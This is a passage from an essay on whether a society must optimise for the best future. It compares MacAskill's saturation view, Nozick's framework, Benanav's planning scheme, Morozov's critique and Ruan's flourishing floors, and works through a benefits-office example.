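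Commitment also conflicts with keeping decisions reversible, because a promise that people can drop at any moment won't hold them when temptation or competition grows. The dockworkers' contract is a compromise. It binds the ports for six years, long enough for a young crane operator to count on the job for a while, and then both sides have to negotiate again using what they have learned about the machines.

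## Whether a whole society has to be optimised to be good

The dockworkers' contract, the Amish rules on telephones and California's law on firing each deal with one kind of practice. People could get many such decisions right individually and still end up with a far worse society than they could have had. Some philosophers think this is likely unless people deliberately aim for the best outcome. Their critics doubt that anyone can say in advance what the best outcome is, and other writers have designed institutions meant to work without a single goal.

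### How a pleasant future could fall short

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how close humanity would come to its full potential if it survived but made no serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcome. They compare futures with a "best feasible" one, which would happen only if things went exceptionally well. A "mostly great" future has at least half the value of the best feasible one, and a "eutopia" has at least 90 per cent.

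Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a world that most people would be delighted to live in. A hundred billion people are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals suffer very little. They argue that this world could still lose most of the available value through a mistake that its inhabitants never notice. It might be far too small, if a larger population of happy people would be better. Its people might own digital minds that deserve rights, or give votes to so many digital minds that distinctively human values disappear. Its people might also design blissful beings with no knowledge or friends, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves, but if only pleasure matters, friendships waste resources. So there is often no choice that every reasonable moral view would approve.

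A future has less than "half the value" of a eutopia, as the term is used here, if a coin toss between eutopia and early extinction would be better than that future for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conclusion implies that we should prefer a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem wonderful. They admit that this isn't intuitively obvious.

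### Multiplying or averaging

One of their arguments is that a society's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored from 0 to 1. The result is very different if value is the average of the same scores:

| Scores on ten factors | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

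Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine drawing the scores at random. With five independent factors multiplied together, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best future in a thousand has a value of about 0.48 and the average future about 0.03. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half the value of the best. If value were the average of the five scores instead, about 69 per cent would reach the halfway mark. If the scores were still multiplied but always rose and fell together, about 13 per cent would.

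Multiplying is right when each factor determines how much the others are worth, as when total wellbeing is calculated as the number of people times their average wellbeing. If a factor adds the same amount regardless of the others, as beautiful buildings might in a happy town or a miserable one, averaging is right. A good test is to set one factor to zero and see whether the society still has any value. A society of machines that feel nothing may well be worthless however free and diverse it is, but a happy and free society without any art is surely better than extinction, so some factors probably multiply and others don't.

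Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the values of different goods multiply together, partly because personal wealth seems to work this way, since the richest people tend to do well on every factor that produces wealth. But evidence about how causes combine to produce wealth doesn't show how several goods combine in value.

Someone who thinks a zero on any factor ruins everything can still reject the figure of 0.11. Taking the tenth root of the product turns 0.11 back into 0.8 and ranks every pair of societies in the same order as the product does. The two formulas give different results only for gambles. Under the product, a 12 per cent chance of a perfect society, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed 0.8 on every factor, whereas under the tenth root the chance of perfection would have to be above 80 per cent. As with Harsanyi's theorem, a ranking of outcomes doesn't determine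 which risks are worth taking, and most people would probably refuse the 12 per cent gamble.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument doesn't depend on multiplying. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. They also consider theories that put a ceiling on value. If such a theory counts good and bad things separately, a tiny share of bad things across a vast civilisation can cancel most of the good. They find only one narrow family of theories on which a mostly great future is easy to reach, and they think those theories have serious problems.

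All of these theories can rank any two futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that they set aside moral views that can't, and Berlin's is one of those views. If justice and mercy can't be measured on a common scale, "half as good as the best" may have no meaning, and a society can have no better alternative without being the best. A pluralist should still worry about a future that is worse on every value than another future people could have had.

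A society can fall short of the best without being bad. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that many of the futures they rate below the best would be wonderful in absolute terms. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value needn't be barren. People can also reach a narrow target by aiming for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the sequel, observes that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed to build them. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill recommends working towards "viatopia", a temporary state from which a society can guide itself towards a near-best future. He doesn't want anyone to fix the target now.

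### Saturationism

MacAskill has since proposed a theory in which variety is valuable in itself. In Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that grew out of work with Christian Tarsney, he compares two worlds of the same size. In one, people lead very good lives of enormously different kinds. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. The first seems better to him, but most theories of value favour the copies. His argument is short:

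1. Raise everyone in the varied world to the welfare of its best-off member. Nobody loses, so this is an improvement.
2. The improved world now has the same welfare levels as the world of copies. A theory that looks only at welfare levels must count the two as equally good.
3. The world of copies is therefore better than the original varied world.

To avoid this conclusion, MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience brightens its own point and those nearby, but each additional similar experience adds less, and each point has a maximum brightness. A world's value is the total brightness from good experiences minus the total from bad ones.

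Suppose there are nine kinds of life, and a kind with total welfare x contributes x/(x + 1) to a society's value. Nine people with a welfare of 1 each produce a value of 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 if they all lead different kinds of life, but only 9/10 = 0.9 if they all lead the same kind. In MacAskill's own toy version, where experiences also add to the value of neighbouring kinds, the value of a world of copies stays below 6 however large the world grows, while the value of a varied world can approach 9.

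Under this theory, a change can make everyone better off but reduce the value of the world. If the nine people all switch to one identical life with a welfare of 2, each is twice as well off, but the value falls from 4.5 to 0.95. This is another case of the conflict with unanimity that Kaplow and Shavell proved. MacAskill accepts this conflict and keeps the Pareto principle only for comparisons between worlds with the same kinds of experience. Elliott Thornley, whom *The Reified Referent* quotes, objects that nobody benefits from the extra variety. MacAskill answers that he isn't claiming each person in the varied world is better off.

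MacAskill agrees that variety is often useful as a means, for instance because it helps people learn, but suggests that it also matters in itself. He thinks that most people, if they could live for an extraordinarily long time, would want many wonderful experiences rather than the single best one repeated for ever, even with a guarantee against boredom. This is a good reason to think that variety matters within a life, where one person enjoys it all, but weaker evidence that it matters between lives.

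MacAskill concedes that he chose the theory's structure partly because it gives the results he wants. He thinks the strongest objection to it concerns suffering. If the badness of suffering saturates, as the value of good experiences does, then adding more suffering of a familiar kind to an already terrible world hardly makes it worse. If it doesn't saturate, a tiny risk of enough suffering can outweigh almost any benefit.

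Saturationism also gives little guidance to a town or country today. According to the Forethought essay, approaching the limit of value would probably take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. For populations like the present one, the theory gives nearly the same results as adding up everyone's welfare, so it offers almost no support to someone who wants to keep a street market for the sake of variety.

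### Whether anyone could draw the map

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees that a varied world is better than a world of copies but disputes the reason. The institute, which runs fellowships for people who build AI, argues that people need variety to discover what is worth caring about. It draws on Mill's idea of experiments of living and on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that nobody can know today what people will learn only tomorrow. A theorist therefore can't draw the colour wheel in advance, because the people whose lives would show what belongs on it haven't lived yet. If he draws it to match his own intuitions, his calculations will only reproduce those intuitions.

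The institute concedes that saturationism gives better results than adding up welfare, that some futures are much better than others, and that there is nothing wrong with comparing them. But if some futures are much better, something makes them better, and MacAskill's theory could be right about what that is even if nobody can do the calculation. The institute's account also doesn't explain very well why people prefer the varied world in the original comparison. They prefer it even after MacAskill has stipulated how good every life in both worlds is, which leaves nothing about those lives to discover.

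The reply is much stronger against giving a machine saturationism as a target. The machine would need the whole map, including how similar grief is to nostalgia and how much room each takes up. Its designers would have to invent most of those numbers, and the machine would then optimise according to them.

More computing power wouldn't solve this problem. Cosma Shalizi, an American statistician, made a similar argument about economic planning in a 2012 essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*. Faster computers help a planner with the enormous mathematical problem of finding the best use of a country's resources. But the planner first needs an objective that sets, for example, how many pairs of shoes are worth a hospital bed. A computer can't supply that objective, and citizens who try to agree on one face the same difficulties as the care home's board. Markets don't avoid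 the question either, since they give more weight to people with more money.

### Institutions without a single target

The American philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that a society needn't choose an objective. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for all of them. His utopia is a framework in which people can found, join and leave communities. A community may be strict, egalitarian or devout, as long as it doesn't force anyone to join or stay. The state protects people against violence, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. The conflicts Berlin described then need no general solution, because one community can favour justice and another mercy.

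Like local votes, the framework works badly for people who can't easily move. Nozick recognised that children are a particular problem, because they don't choose their community and need to learn about the alternatives. Some goods, such as the climate, also can't vary between neighbouring communities the way days of rest can.

In *A new framework for a multi-dimensional economy built around human complexity*, Aaron Benanav wants institutions that handle trade-offs across a whole economy without reducing everything to a single metric. He described them in two 2025 *New Left Review* essays, which Evgeny Morozov summarises in The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*. Benanav holds that capitalism optimises profit and Soviet-style socialism optimised output. He would replace both with ongoing political choices among efficiency, ecological sustainability, good work, free time and care.

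His scheme has two kinds of money. People receive credits, including a basic income, which they can spend on consumption but cannot trade. Firms and public bodies use points, which they can spend only on production and investment. The Autonomy Institute's *Beyond capitalism* explains that this cuts the link between economic activity and private wealth, and that elected boards for each sector take over investment from financial markets. A public statistical system, the Data Matrix, shows the consequences of each plan, such as how many homes the country could build while also cutting emissions and shortening the working week. Firms still compete, but on measures that citizens choose. A publicly funded "Free Sector" lets artists, movements and associations explore new values without having to justify themselves first.

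Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, makes a less sweeping proposal, which keeps markets and profits but limits what they can trade away. The paper, an August preprint, asks how to judge an economy in which AI can do most cognitive work. Ruan would assess each use of AI by what it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish, and would report its physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary effects separately. Institutions could trade one kind of benefit for another only above agreed floors, of which four kinds are especially important:

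- **Basic flourishing:** health, material security and protection from severe isolation or distress.
- **Agency:** freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, and the chance to leave or to appeal to a human.
- **Distribution:** no severe harm to a minority in return for small gains to many people.
- **The planet:** natural conditions that money can't recreate.

Ruan imagines two firms that use the same AI system to halve the labour needed per unit of output. One dismisses people quickly and passes the gains to shareholders, while the other phases in the change, shares profits and shortens working hours. The firms are about equally productive, but Ruan's accounts can favour the second. Ruan warns against giving any such score to an AI system as its single reward, and wants public debate rather than a formula to settle the floors and weights.

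### Morozov's dispute with Benanav

Morozov's main objection in The Ideas Letter is that AI helps form the values that are supposed to govern it. In his reading of Benanav's scheme, people work out their values in politics or the Free Sector, and the investment boards then apply them to technology. But nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and the habit is already changing what people think about authorship, teaching and intimacy. By the time a board decides how AI should serve those values, AI will already have altered them. More democracy won't solve this problem, because AI changes the voters' values too.

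Morozov would rather have many experiments. For example, a city might run an open model trained on public documents, with residents setting the rules for its use in schools and clinics. People could live with such arrangements for a while, then change or abandon them.

In the reply that Morozov quotes, Benanav says this misrepresents him as wanting society to fix its values in advance, give them weights and apply them administratively. In his scheme, values are "clarified, contested, and recomposed over time" as people act and face the consequences. In *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov answers that he had credited Benanav with this view all along. He objects that the original essays never explain how this happens. They describe how values pass from the Free Sector to the boards and then to the firms, but not how lessons from production get back. He adds that competing firms with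 strict budgets will pursue even care as efficiently as they can, so efficiency will still govern how every other value is pursued.

If Morozov's quotations are representative, Benanav needs a fuller account of how work changes people's values. But the boards would at least see the results of their earlier investments, and their members would use the technology themselves. Morozov's city has the same circularity, because the residents who judge its model will have grown used to it. He accepts that any society will have to live with this problem rather than solve it. Experiments reduce it, because a city that adopted the model could compare itself with one that didn't.

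### When two criteria conflict

Suppose a benefits office has 1,000 staff hours a week. It has 3,000 urgent payments to make, which take 15 minutes each, and 400 appeals to hear, which take an hour each, so doing everything would take 1,150 hours. If it makes every payment on time, it can hear only 250 appeals. If it hears every appeal, 600 payments will be late.

A formula that multiplies factors ranks the options immediately. If each factor is the share of the work done, putting payments first scores 1 × 0.625, or about 0.63, and putting appeals first scores 0.8 × 1 = 0.80. But this gives an office that hears no appeals a score of zero, however well it handles payments. If such an office scored 0.5 on appeals instead of 0, putting payments first would score 0.81, slightly more than putting appeals first. Saturationism would in effect add up the welfare of the people involved, so somebody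 would still have to compare a late payment with a lost hearing.

Nozick's minimal state wouldn't run a benefits office, but communities within it could set up their own. One might prioritise payments and another might prioritise appeals, and claimants could choose which community to live in. But a claimant waiting for an urgent payment can rarely afford to move.

Benanav proposes that an elected board debate the matter and decide. This settles who chooses but not how, and with three or more plans, majorities on the board could prefer plan A to B, B to C, and C to A. The board's great advantage is that it controls investment, so it can give the office enough points to hire more staff and prevent the same conflict from returning next year.

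Morozov would judge arrangements by whether they enlarge what people can do and be. A late payment and a lost hearing both reduce that, so his test isn't enough to choose between them, but trying both arrangements might show which does more damage.

For Ruan, the conflict is between two floors, since the payments protect material security and the appeals protect agency. The paper lists four ways to enforce floors: absolute limits, strict priority, vetoes and steep penalties. They would lead the office to different results:

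| How the office enforces the floors | Payments on time | Appeals heard |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits | No plan is allowed | No plan is allowed |
| Strict priority for payments | 3,000 | 250 |
| Strict priority for appeals | 2,400 | 400 |
| A veto for each group of claimants | As before | As before |
| Penalty of 1 per late payment and 3 per unheard appeal | 3,000 | 250 |
| Penalty of 1 per late payment and 5 per unheard appeal | 2,400 | 400 |

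Penalties give the office an exchange rate between payments and appeals again, which the floors were meant to prevent. Ruan leaves such choices to democratic and professional bodies, and accepts that some options may remain unranked. That is reasonable, but the choice of method will matter as much as the choice of floors, even outside rare emergencies. Ruan cites evidence that humanity has already crossed several planetary boundaries, so a government with absolute limits might have no permitted options.

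The office may be able to avoid the choice by becoming more efficient at one task. If software cut the time for each payment from 15 minutes to 12, the office would save the 150 hours it lacks, and the staff could make every payment and hear every appeal. This works only if whoever sets the budget lets the office keep the saved hours.
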